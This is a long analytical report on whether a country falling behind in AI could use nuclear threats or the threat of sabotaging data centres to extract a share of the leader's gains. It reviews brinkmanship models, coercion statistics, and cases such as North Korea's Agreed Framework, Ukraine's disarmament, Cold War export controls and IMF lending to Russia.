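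In Powell's analysis of missile defence, a defence reduces the losses a state expects from a nuclear attack, which raises its limit. In the example here, a defence would have to prevent 90% of the leader's losses to raise its limit from 1% to 9%. Powell found that defences have modest effects on who backs down unless they are very good. They also make the balance of resolve less clear, so the defended state presses harder and a nuclear strike on it becomes more likely. Only an almost flawless defence makes an attack less likely than it would be with no defence. A leader that had protected most of its industry might therefore refuse to share its gains and be more likely to suffer a nuclear attack.

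The formula's deeper weakness is that it treats a country's destruction as a large sum of money. Under the formula, a government with a limit of 9% would accept about a one in eleven chance of nuclear war to gain income worth a tenth of what it would lose in the war. Few governments would take that bet. If both sides are cautious, both limits fall, and we can no longer use the formula to predict which side would quit first.

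### Whether being left behind threatens a vital interest

Fearon discusses AI and nuclear weapons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. Conflict between nuclear powers, he writes, is more like an auction, won by the side willing to run a higher risk of escalation or suffer limited nuclear damage. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk, so how much each side cares about the issue matters at least as much as its conventional strength.

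Fearon uses North Korea as an example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of the United States', and its economy is tiny compared with either. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like this would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon adds that America's much larger arsenal has given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim government stop its nuclear programme.

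He expects this to remain true if AI makes one country enormously richer. A nuclear state without AGI would be dangerous to invade, and it could resist extortion on "truly vital interests" by responding to threats with actions that raise the risk of nuclear war. But the leading country would probably have nuclear weapons too, and could resist a demand for a share of its gains in the same way.

Goldstein and Salib argue that whether a nuclear threat is credible depends on the interest it protects. America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence and Americans would not risk a Russian strike over it. In their view, a United States that had lost the AGI race could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. It would lose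 "the power to police the globe", and the AI leader could win proxy wars with little fear of nuclear retaliation.

A share of AI income seems less vital than the South China Sea, and the threat would have to change the status quo instead of defending it. Goldstein and Salib write that if AGI allowed one country to disable every other nuclear arsenal, that country might demand tribute under threat of annihilation. It could do so because nobody could strike back, but the leader could strike back against a lagging state that made the same demand.

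Being left behind in AI might still threaten a state's vital interests if more than income were at stake. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example by destroying their infrastructure with cyberweapons, but could not disable their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could disable those too and do what it liked with its rivals. The paper compares the sole owner of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated losing to an adversary as worse than nuclear war.

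For a government that thought this way, the limit could be very high. Suppose it believed that domination by the leader would be half as bad as nuclear war. The loss from giving in would then equal the further loss from war, so the stake would equal D and the limit would be 50%. Powell reaches a similar conclusion about the survival of a small state's regime, which will generally run more risk to stay in power than the United States will run to remove it. Both sides usually know this.

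A lagging state may struggle to both win a share of AI gains and keep it. If its nuclear deterrent will remain survivable, falling behind is much less likely to threaten its existence, so a threat of war over a share is hard to believe. If the deterrent is going to fail, the threat is easier to believe, but the weapons will soon be useless. The state's position is strongest while its weapons still work but its government expects them to stop working.

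A government in that position would probably want limits on the leader's AI, or enough technology to keep its own deterrent working, rather than money. A demand for technology is therefore easier to believe than a demand for income, although the leader would also be more willing to run risks to refuse it.

The leading state may be able to avoid testing a nuclear threat by moving ahead gradually. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a state with a large lead could demand one concession at a time, each too small to fight over, and build up its advantage in between. The essay warns that this is dangerous because nobody can predict when a demand will stop seeming small, which depends on how a national leader sees the regime's survival, domestic politics and personal honour. The lagging state can also make small demands. If the share were worth 1 instead of 10, the highest risk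 the leading state would accept to keep it would fall to about 0.1%, so the lagging state would only have to run a very small risk to get it. But the lagging state would have to keep creating crises to collect many small shares, while the leading state could widen its lead by continuing to develop AI.

### Threatening the AI projects instead

A lagging state might find it easier to threaten the source of the gains than the leader's cities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers can already do this, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to get far enough ahead in AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage its projects, covertly at first and by attacking data centres if necessary. Since every state can expect this, none should be able to reach superintelligence alone.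 Data centres are hard to protect, and Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that building them deep underground would take several times as long as usual and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

This threat is more believable than a threat of nuclear war over income. A state can carry out a small part of it without destroying itself, and then escalate. More importantly, carrying it out would delay the AI that the state fears, while nuclear war would not improve the state's position at all.

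Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy reviews the argument and its critics in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He assumes that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, and he splits the argument into three claims. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. The second is that, if so, China would act and set American AI back by at least six months. The third is that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. He gives the first claim a probability of about 70% and the other two about 60% each, or about 25% for all three together. These are personal judgments, but they show how a threat can be fairly plausible at each step and still be more likely to fail than to work.

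The critics he cites doubt the second claim mainly because China would fear escalation. Nuclear powers have avoided major direct conflicts with each other, and the United States might treat an attack on its data centres as an attack on its economy and armed forces. China might also decide that it could catch up without attacking. It is also hard to say when an attack would be justified, because AI development has no obvious moment like a missile launch. The leader could add computing power gradually without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to act.

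Delaney replies to some of these objections. An unclear line can still deter, and Russia is probably deterred by its uncertainty about when NATO would shoot down its aircraft. A state can also make its line clearer by starting with minor sabotage, which shows what it objects to and leaves time to negotiate. But the United States might still think China was bluffing, since, as Delaney notes, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

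All of this is about stopping the gains, but a lagging state that wants a share needs the leader to keep producing them. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat gives states leverage to demand transparency from rivals, such as inspections, but they do not suggest it could bring in money.

A threat of sabotage could win the lagging state a share if it would carry out the threat when refused. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the leader's gains are 1,000 and the lagging state could normally expect 50 for its cooperation. Suppose also that the leader would lose 400 from sabotage, and that sabotage would be worth 120 to the lagging state, even after American retaliation, because it would gain time to catch up. The lagging state would then prefer sabotage to 50, so the leader would have to offer about 120, which is much less than the 400 it would otherwise lose. If retaliation made sabotage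 worth less than 50, the leader could ignore the threat.

But the 120 comes from slowing the leader down. A government that wanted to slow the leader because it feared for its survival would not feel safer with a yearly payment while the leader's AI kept improving. It might even refuse the money, and the leader would have little reason to offer it. The threat is easiest to exchange for a share that also reduces the fear, which is again a reason to share technology and access to models. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists technology-sharing agreements among the rewards that could make a rival prefer the status quo to attacking AI projects.

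Secrecy is another obstacle. A state can secretly delay a rival's project, and Mueller points out that the victim may not know whom to punish. But a state cannot collect a payment for stopping sabotage that it denies. To demand payment, it would have to take responsibility for the threat, and the leading state would then know whom to retaliate against. The leverage would also shrink if the leading state protected its data centres or spread its AI training over many places.

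Delaney thinks the most likely bargain is a joint slowdown, in which China limits its own AI in return for American limits. That would work for two countries that both have advanced AI. He says Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, because it cannot compete in AI otherwise. Russia would also have little AI development to give up, so it could mainly offer to leave the leading country's AI projects alone.

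## How often nuclear coercion has worked

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017), in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, examined 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 on which a government made a demand of another and threatened force if it refused. Most of the governments making threats had no nuclear weapons, and they found that those with nuclear weapons did not get their way more often. Other political scientists, using different data, have found that nuclear weapons or larger arsenals do help.

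### Threats with and without nuclear weapons

The 210 occasions come from Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats data set, which ranges from the Cuban missile crisis to obscure disputes such as the 1995 quarrel between Eritrea and Yemen over the Hanish Islands. Troop movements can count as a threat if they come with a demand. Sechser leaves out demands between states already at war.

The unit of analysis is a pair of one challenger and one target. Challengers sometimes make a demand together, so the 210 occasions produce 242 pairs. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counts as a success if the target meets every demand without the challenger having to use force.

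| | Nuclear-armed challengers | Other challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Predicted success, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| Predicted success against targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% |
| Demands over territory or leadership | 51% | 72% |

The gap between 29% and 41% is not statistically significant once Sechser and Fuhrmann control for other factors, including the balance of conventional forces, earlier conflict between the two states, and what was at stake. The results therefore do not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, but they also show no sign that the weapons help. The finding held when Sechser and Fuhrmann counted warheads or compared the two sides' arsenals. It also held when they loosened the definition of success to allow fighting with fewer than 100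 deaths on the target's side, or to include targets that met only some of the demands. Their earlier article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), reported the same finding.

Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the failures of nuclear coercion partly by the limits of the weapons themselves. A challenger usually wants to take something, such as territory, and a nuclear weapon can destroy a city but cannot occupy it. Using one to win a concession would also bring sanctions, isolation and new alliances against the challenger. Few concessions are worth those consequences, because the challenger's survival is rarely at stake. Leaders also dislike brinkmanship because it means giving up control of events. Among about forty failed threats by nuclear-armed challengers, they find significant nuclear brinkmanship in only two crises, between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and between India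 and Pakistan in 2001–2002.

The main weakness is the small number of cases. Nuclear-armed states succeeded only ten times, and these successes come from just seven crises because the data count a joint demand once for each challenger. When France, Britain and the United States made the Bosnian Serbs withdraw their heavy artillery from Sarajevo in 1994, that counted as three successes. By the usual calculation, ten successes in 49 attempts are compatible with an underlying success rate of about 11% to 34%, and the range would be wider if joint demands counted once. The data therefore make a large coercive advantage unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

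Even the successes provide little evidence that nuclear threats work. Challengers implied a nuclear attack in only two of the seven crises, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962, and Sechser and Fuhrmann think the weapons' effect was ambiguous in both. In the other five, such as the American threat that restored Haiti's elected president in 1994, nobody made a nuclear threat.

### Crises between nuclear powers

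Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) appeared in the same journal issue as Sechser and Fuhrmann's article and reached a very different conclusion. Building on brinkmanship theory, Kroenig argues that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore accept a higher risk of one.

Kroenig tested this on crises between nuclear-armed states, using the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data set. Each of the 52 observations is one state facing one nuclear-armed opponent in one crisis, and a state wins if it achieves its basic goals. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he reports that states with the superior arsenal were over ten times more likely to win than states with the inferior one. If the superior side won half the time, the other side would win about once in twenty.

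Beardsley and Asal's *Winning with the Bomb* (2009) used the same data set for crises from 1945 to 2000 but included states without nuclear weapons. It also paired each state with each of its opponents and examined which side prevailed. Nuclear-armed states were more likely to prevail against opponents without nuclear weapons, and those crises tended to be much shorter than crises in which neither side had them. The advantage was smaller when both sides were nuclear-armed.

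Sechser and Fuhrmann object that both studies depend on data collected for another purpose. About 85% of the crises in the ICB data contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Congolese rebels took hundreds of civilians hostage, and Belgian paratroopers flown in on American transport aircraft rescued many of them. The Soviet Union denounced the operation. The data record an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. These outcomes are two of Kroenig's 52 observations, and both favour the side with more warheads.

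In the ICB data, winning a war also counts as winning a crisis. In 1991 the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Researchers using the data often count this as a victory for a nuclear power, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat, because Iraq had refused to leave. Their definition is closer to what a lagging state would need, since such a state might be able to frighten the leading state into sharing its AI gains but could not expect to take them by winning a war.

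Kroenig defended his result in an exchange on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, arguing that scholars had long accepted the ICB data and that the relationship between superiority and victory appeared in both simple comparisons and regressions. It also held both for all states and for nuclear-armed states alone.

Governments act as if the nuclear balance matters. According to *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, recent scholars have argued that states constantly try to cancel out their rivals' nuclear advantages and to make their rivals' forces less able to survive an attack. That would make little sense if the balance had no effect on political outcomes, although governments sometimes spend money on useless weapons.

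A larger arsenal might also be a proxy for other strengths. For much of the nuclear age, the United States had more warheads than its opponents, along with the largest economy and very powerful conventional forces. Kroenig's 52 observations are too few to separate the effects of these advantages well. This may not matter much to a lagging state, though, because it would probably be weaker in all three.

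In *Survivability not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev revisit Kroenig's question and argue that the important thing about a nuclear force is whether it can survive an attack. If so, a small state with a few well-hidden missiles would not be at a disadvantage just because the leader in AI had thousands. But the leader would presumably have a survivable deterrent too, so the lagging state would be its equal in a crisis, with no special power to extract concessions.

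### One crisis, two verdicts

How researchers classify a few crises can decide the result. In 1969 the Soviet Union demanded that China negotiate over their disputed border, and China agreed after minor fighting. Sechser and Fuhrmann classify this as a failure in their main count, because the fighting came before China agreed, but as a success under a looser definition. Later in their book, they call the case "apparently successful" nuclear coercion.

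The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (April 2026) re-examines four crises that advocates of superiority cite as proof: Cuba in 1962, the Sino-Soviet conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and Kargil, the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan. Drawing on declassified documents and transcripts, it argues that the advocates neglected some of the evidence and read the rest selectively. Reclassifying even four crises could greatly change the results from a data set of 52 observations.

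Better counting may not settle the dispute. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) notes that various studies have found no effect of nuclear weapons on crises, a limited one or a substantial one. It argues that the findings differ because nuclear crises do not all work in the same way, so the average effect depends on which crises researchers include and how they model them. A superpower confrontation in which both sides fear losing control has little in common with an American demand that a small country release a ship. Whichever average is right, a crisis over AI gains might work differently from past ones.

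### Threats that nobody had to make

All of these studies cover only confrontations. But a government that expects a nuclear-armed state to win might give way before a confrontation begins, and that concession would not appear in the data.

Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, looked for this quieter kind of influence. They reasoned that states adjust their bargains to fit their power, so nuclear weapons could change who gets what without changing how often states fight. They compared how often other countries gave diplomatic recognition to states with and without nuclear weapons. Because states in dangerous neighbourhoods are more likely both to build the bomb and to end up in conflicts, they also modelled the decision to build it. They found that nuclear weapons increase diplomatic status and have little effect on whether states fight.

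Their estimate of the effect on recognition is 0.168, about five times its standard error of 0.033, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data and got the same figure, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test the study's assumptions. For this report, the main weakness is that the study measures recognition, which requires little of other governments. A government might send an ambassador to a nuclear-armed state without sending it any money. The same factors that let a state afford a nuclear programme can also make it important enough to attract embassies.

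Quiet concessions could nevertheless explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a nuclear-armed state and a non-nuclear one each want 20 things from other countries. The nuclear-armed state gets eight without making a threat, because the other countries fear that it will make one. It threatens force over the remaining 12 and gets two. The non-nuclear state gets two without a threat, makes 18 threats and gets six. A list of threats would record a success rate of 17% for the nuclear-armed state and 33% for the non-nuclear one, which is close to the pattern in the table above. But the nuclear-armed state got ten things in total, and the non-nuclear state got eight.

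Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for several effects of this kind. They found that nuclear-armed challengers were less likely than others to make demands over territory or leadership, so they do not seem to fail more because they choose harder disputes. They also estimated the chances that a state makes a threat and that the threat succeeds together, and the result hardly changed. These checks are good evidence against the suspicion that nuclear states threaten over harder issues. They are weaker evidence about private concessions, because a statistical correction can use only the causes that researchers have measured, and governments have good reason to hide that they gave in.

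Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that both camps draw unwarranted conclusions because they neglect this problem. At each step, from making a threat to answering one or conceding, a government weighs what it could gain against the risk. Governments with little at stake or weak forces tend to drop out early, so two states still in a crisis at a late stage probably have a similar mix of commitment and capability. Nuclear weapons may then seem to have little effect on the crisis, even if they decided who dropped out. Their influence would also be hidden in Powell's model of brinkmanship, where states that know each other's resolve settle without a crisis.

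Given this kind of selection, a lagging state might get something without ever threatening war. A leading state might offer a nuclear-armed rival its best AI models on easier terms because it wants good relations, and no researcher would record a coercive success. But the lagging state would get these benefits through ordinary diplomacy, and might then have little left to gain from an open threat.

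### How unlike these demands a share of AI gains would be

Sechser and Fuhrmann list the demands that nuclear-armed states made after 1945. These states wanted other governments to withdraw troops, release hostages, stop supporting rebels, hand over terrorists, reopen waterways or admit weapons inspectors. None demanded money or technology. One reason may be that states rarely think such threats would work, in which case the lack of such demands is evidence that the threats would fail. Another may be that no rival had gains worth the risk before AI.

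A share of AI gains would probably also be a continuing payment. Most demands on the list are for something a government can do once, such as leaving an island, and a challenger that gets it can end the crisis. A yearly payment requires the leading state to give in every year. The closest parallel on the list is Iraq's treatment of weapons inspectors. An American threat got them readmitted in 1997, which counts as a success, but the United States and Britain made the same demand in 1998 and failed.

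The record also weakens the idea that a very rich AI leader would give in to a demand because it could easily spare what was asked. American threats failed to make North Korea release the intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968, Cambodia release the merchant ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, or Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979. Giving in would have done very little harm to each target's security, and each faced a much stronger opponent. Governments apparently care about more than what they would materially lose by conceding, and a leader might refuse a small demand because it resented being threatened.

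The states in these confrontations were also very different from a lagging state and an AI leader. The United States, Britain and France made more than half of the threats by nuclear-armed states, mostly against much poorer countries without nuclear weapons. Only seven of the threats on the lists had a nuclear-armed target, and three of those succeeded: the Soviet threat to Britain over Suez, and the American threats to the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba in 1962 and a submarine base there in 1970. In all three, the challenger had the larger arsenal. The lists contain no case of a poor nuclear state threatening a much richer one that also had nuclear weapons. They end in 2001, before North Korea tested a nuclear weapon and before Russia's threats over Ukraine.

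Neither the challenger's survival nor its government's was at stake in any of the failed cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann's pessimistic figures therefore apply more to a lagging state that wants income than to one that expects the leading state to use AI to overthrow its government.

### What a lagging state should expect from each study

Sechser and Fuhrmann's results suggest that the lagging state's arsenal would add little to its bargaining power. The state would have to rely on its conventional and economic strength, where the leader would be far ahead. Its threats would probably succeed less than 20% of the time, since most of the nuclear-armed challengers behind that success rate were stronger than their targets. In the earlier example, it would end up with little more than the 50 it gets for its cooperation.

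Kroenig's results are worse for the lagging state. If the side with more warheads tends to win, a lagging state with a small arsenal would usually lose a crisis with the leader, and the leader could use the same advantage to make its own demands. Against the United States, this would apply to every other nuclear power except Russia, whose arsenal is similar in size. A lagging state could try to build more warheads, but the leader could do the same with far more money.

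Beardsley and Asal find that nuclear states have an advantage against non-nuclear opponents, but a lagging state would not have this advantage against a leader that also has nuclear weapons. The AI industry depends on non-nuclear countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply advanced chips or the machines that make them. Threatening one of these suppliers might work better than threatening the leader, but the leader would have strong reasons to protect them, and some are American allies. The confrontation could then become one between two nuclear powers.

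Gartzke and Jo's findings suggest that nuclear weapons would bring the lagging state a modest gain even if it made no threats. Other governments would take it more seriously and might give it a larger role in negotiations over AI. A count of diplomatic ties cannot show whether that would bring in income.

Nuclear weapons might help a lagging state more by protecting it while it applies other kinds of pressure. Downes and Glaser point out that a state that acquires them can deter its opponent from using its own, and may then be more willing to use conventional forces. In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states show restraint in using violence. If a lagging state sabotaged the leader's data centres, its arsenal might therefore limit the leader's retaliation, which would make the sabotage harder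 to prevent.

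## When nuclear arms or programmes have brought money or technology

None of the nuclear-armed states on Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists threatened force to get money or technology. Still, several governments have received money or technology from richer countries because they had nuclear weapons or could build them.

### North Korea's fuel oil

In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It had a working reactor at Yongbyon and a plant that could extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. North Korean officials then signalled that they would not build the bomb if the United States made economic and political concessions. *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), by the political scientist Tristan Volpe, treats this as a model case of blackmail.

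Under the *Agreed Framework* of October 1994, North Korea would freeze its reactor and plutonium plant and stop building two larger reactors. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, and for 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. Officially, the oil replaced energy lost through the freeze, so neither government had to call it a reward.

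The freeze stopped North Korea from making more plutonium, but the country did not have to hand over what it already had. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2002), US intelligence agencies thought North Korea had probably made at least one nuclear weapon. International inspectors would settle the question only after much of the reactor project was complete.

In *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (2014), the Congressional Research Service added up American aid from 1995 to 2013:

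| Type of American aid | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Food | 708 |
| Fuel oil under the Agreed Framework | 404 |
| Fuel oil under a later deal | 146 |
| Help with disabling nuclear facilities | 45 |
| Medical supplies and other aid | 11 |
| Total | 1,314 |

The three items of American aid tied to North Korea's nuclear programme came to about $595 million between 1995 and 2009, or $40 million a year. Food aid was officially humanitarian, though the Clinton administration also used it to bring North Korea into security talks. Total American aid peaked in 1999 at $287 million, roughly 0.003% of American output.

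The reactors would have cost far more, $4.6 billion according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security. The United States left South Korea and Japan to pay for most of them. The international consortium in charge, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), had spent $1.56 billion when the project ended, $1.13 billion of it from South Korea, but North Korea got only an unfinished building site with some of the concrete poured.

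The deal lasted eight years, and both sides had a part in ending it. According to the Arms Control Association, the first reactor was due in 2003 but would not have run before 2008, partly because a North Korean missile test in 1998 had damaged relations. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. KEDO stopped the oil that November, and within two months North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the treaty. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who had wanted to end the agreement, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for". KEDO cancelled the reactors in 2006 and blamed North Korea's failure to do its part.

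Even so, the United States may have got good value. Thomas Hubbard, a former ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by then.

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Four months later, the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and Japan promised it further aid. It would receive a million tons of fuel oil, or goods of equal value, in instalments as it shut down and disabled its nuclear facilities at Yongbyon. About three quarters of this arrived. Japan sent nothing because of a dispute over Japanese citizens whom North Korea had abducted. In 2009 North Korea left the six-party talks and tested a second device.

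American aid then almost stopped. In February 2012 the United States offered 240,000 tons of food alongside a North Korean promise to suspend testing, but withdrew the offer after North Korea launched a satellite that April. The Korea Times reported that in 2011 North Korea demanded $5.7 billion in compensation for the unfinished reactors, in reply to KEDO's claims against it. Neither side is known to have paid the other.

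North Korea received less from the United States as its arsenal grew, but the arsenal may not be the reason, because two broken deals would have made any American government wary. China kept sending food with few conditions, but it is North Korea's ally.

### Why a half-built programme sells better

Volpe, who studies how governments bargain with *nuclear latency* (the technical ability to build nuclear weapons), has a theory that would explain this decline. A government that offers not to build the bomb must convince other governments that it will build it if they refuse its terms and that it won't if they accept them. As its programme advances, the threat becomes easier to believe but the promise becomes harder to believe.

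In *Atomic Leverage* (2017), Volpe argues that a country is best placed to bargain when it first becomes able to produce enriched uranium or plutonium. Before that, others can stop the programme. In the 1970s South Korea tried to buy a French plutonium plant, partly to keep American troops from leaving. The United States threatened to reconsider the whole alliance, and South Korea cancelled the contract.

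After that moment, a believable promise requires deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections. Scientists, officers and politicians also come to depend on the programme and resist trading it away. Volpe thinks this may be why North Korea's leaders gave up so little after 2007, though he allows they may simply have wanted the weapons all along.

In Volpe's account, the countries that did well combined a moderate threat to build a bomb with a strong promise not to. Italy sought more military assistance from its allies in the 1960s, Japan got Okinawa back from the United States in 1972, North Korea made a deal in 1994, and Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2003 for relief from sanctions. North Korea in 2006 and Iran in 2009 were closer to a bomb and offered weaker promises, and both received sanctions. Volpe's 2023 book, according to New Books Network, finds the same trade-off between threat and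 promise in Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

The cases are few, and the United States was the main target in nearly all of them. Knowing whether a promise led to a deal also makes it hard to judge impartially how strong the promise was. But the theory fits the North Korean payments well, and it conflicts with the idea that a country with more nuclear capability can always demand more. The concessions were mostly about security, and apart from energy for North Korea and some aid to Pakistan, few of them made anyone richer.

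### Ukraine's warheads

Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, although Russia kept control of the launch codes. The former American diplomat Steven Pifer recounts the negotiations over these weapons in *The Trilateral Process*. The United States joined the negotiations after talks between Russia and Ukraine seemed to break down in September 1993. According to a Brookings history (2016), the Ukrainians hoped the Americans would be "a friend in court".

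In January 1994 the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia for dismantling. Under the annex to their *Trilateral Statement* (1994), the first step was for Russia to deliver fuel for Ukrainian power stations containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and for Ukraine to hand over at least 200 warheads, both within ten months. The United States would advance Russia $60 million, to be deducted from US payments for Russian uranium. It also promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling missiles, silos and bombers, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1994).

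In return for giving up its nuclear warheads, Ukraine received roughly what its uranium was worth and help with the cost of removing the weapons. Officials quoted by the Deseret News valued the uranium at about $1 billion after processing. Ukraine received nothing extra for whatever influence the warheads might have given it, and it could not have launched them without Russia's codes. One Ukrainian opposition leader said the president had "shamefully surrendered" to American and Russian pressure.

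The exchange went smoothly. *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994) records that the warheads and the fuel would move at the same time, so neither side had to trust the other for long. Twenty years later, Pifer described only minor problems in *Getting Rid of Nukes*.

The political half of the bargain fared much worse. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders, but did not promise to defend them. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded much more of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money, but did not send troops to fight. Pifer noted that Ukraine had not even invoked the memorandum when Russia imposed trade sanctions on it in 2013.

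The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) says one of the main faults of the present treaty system is its failure to protect countries that gave up nuclear arms. It also discusses Libya, whose leader Muammar Gaddafi traded away his nuclear programme in 2003 and was overthrown in 2011 by rebels with NATO air support. HCSS concludes that the system rewards states that pursue nuclear weapons and endangers those that comply. This is reasonable as a conclusion about security, since nobody has invaded North Korea, but it doesn't fit what happened with money, because Ukraine got its fuel when it disarmed and American payments to North Korea ended after it armed.

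A lagging state would probably conclude from Ukraine's case that it should get its share in a form it can use at once, and that it should not give up the weapons that protect it in return.

### The Soviet Union and Western technology

The Soviet Union is a better test of how much money or technology a survivable arsenal can bring in. It was poorer than the United States, wanted American and European technology, and by the 1970s had a nuclear force that no first strike could have eliminated.

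In 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test, the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 report for the US Congress, describes it as an informal organization in which members coordinated their national controls on strategic goods and technology. According to the Jamestown Foundation, CoCom concentrated on goods with a ready military use, such as metals for artillery. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) traces how Western controls on computers changed with economic and political conditions in the 1960s, and how Soviet technology policy changed in response. The controls outlasted the whole Soviet nuclear build-up, and as the Cold War was ending, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, was still urging the US government to keep leading CoCom.

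China had a similar experience before it had nuclear weapons. After it entered the Korean War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to China more tightly than sales to the Soviet Union. They merged the body that enforced these stricter rules into CoCom in 1957, seven years before China's first nuclear test.

The Soviet Union got more trade and technology during détente, the easing of Cold War tensions in the 1970s. When President Nixon met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in May 1972, the talks linked diplomacy, economics and technology transfer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Soviet Commercial Relations* (1973). Yungblyud and Ilyin (2023) trace this "linkage" through Soviet and American documents of the period. The United States relaxed its export rules and offered credits, and expected Soviet cooperation elsewhere in return. At the same summit the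 two countries signed agreements limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences.

Soviet nuclear weapons probably helped to bring this about. The United States had a strong reason to want better relations with a country that could destroy it, and to offer something in return for limits on Soviet missiles. But the Soviet Union could not decide the terms. Congress used the Jackson–Vanik amendment to the Trade Act of 1974 to deny normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Soviet government rejected this condition as interference and abandoned the trade agreement in January 1975.

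The Soviet Union also kept stealing technology it could not buy. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, describes how the KGB used the looser rules of the 1970s to set up front companies that bought Western military technology. Soviet leaders do not seem to have threatened war over export controls, so this history does not show what such a threat would have achieved. But the Soviet Union had a very large and survivable arsenal for decades and was still refused its rivals' best technology.

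### Lending to Russia in the 1990s

After 1991 Western governments worried more about what would happen to the weapons if Russia fell apart than about a Soviet attack. The IMF's official history lists the possible consequences of failure in Russia as an impoverished country of nearly 150 million people, a return to dictatorship, and isolation from a world that feared its nuclear arsenal. Success would bring prosperity, democracy and "a seat in global councils". Lopez-Claros (2002) estimates in *The Role of the International Financial Institutions During the Transition in Russia* that the IMF provided about three quarters of multilateral lending to Russia in the 1990s.

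The largest rescue came in July 1998, when the rouble was under pressure. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that the IMF would lend Russia $11.6 billion, the World Bank $4 billion and Japan $1.5 billion, on top of $5.5 billion already pledged. Russia would get about a third of the money immediately and had to reform its economy in exchange. The Christian Science Monitor reported that President Clinton personally pressed for a quick agreement. It also reported American alarm that Russia was selling two nuclear reactors for $1 billion because it needed cash.

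Commentators often gave Russia's nuclear arsenal as a reason to lend to it. One article in the same newspaper called Russia "special", citing its nuclear weapons, natural resources and educated population. In April 1999 the Los Angeles Times (1999) argued that the IMF had little choice but to lend again, because refusing would lead to a default and alienate a nuclear power. A policy memo from PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, recommended debt relief and warned that the West would have no leverage over Russia after a default, because Russia's nuclear weapons ruled out military punishment.

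These were mostly outsiders' opinions, and the IMF's loans can be explained without the arsenal. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, had received pledges of more than $50 billion in December 1997, over twice the Russian package. Lenders also let Russia devalue the rouble and stop paying part of its debt on 17 August 1998, five weeks after the rescue. *Russia and the IMF*, an article in *Demokratizatsiya*, calls the earlier warnings of a civil war in a nuclear superpower "overblown". Fear for the arsenal may have made lenders more patient with Russia, but they still attached conditions to the loans and expected the money back.

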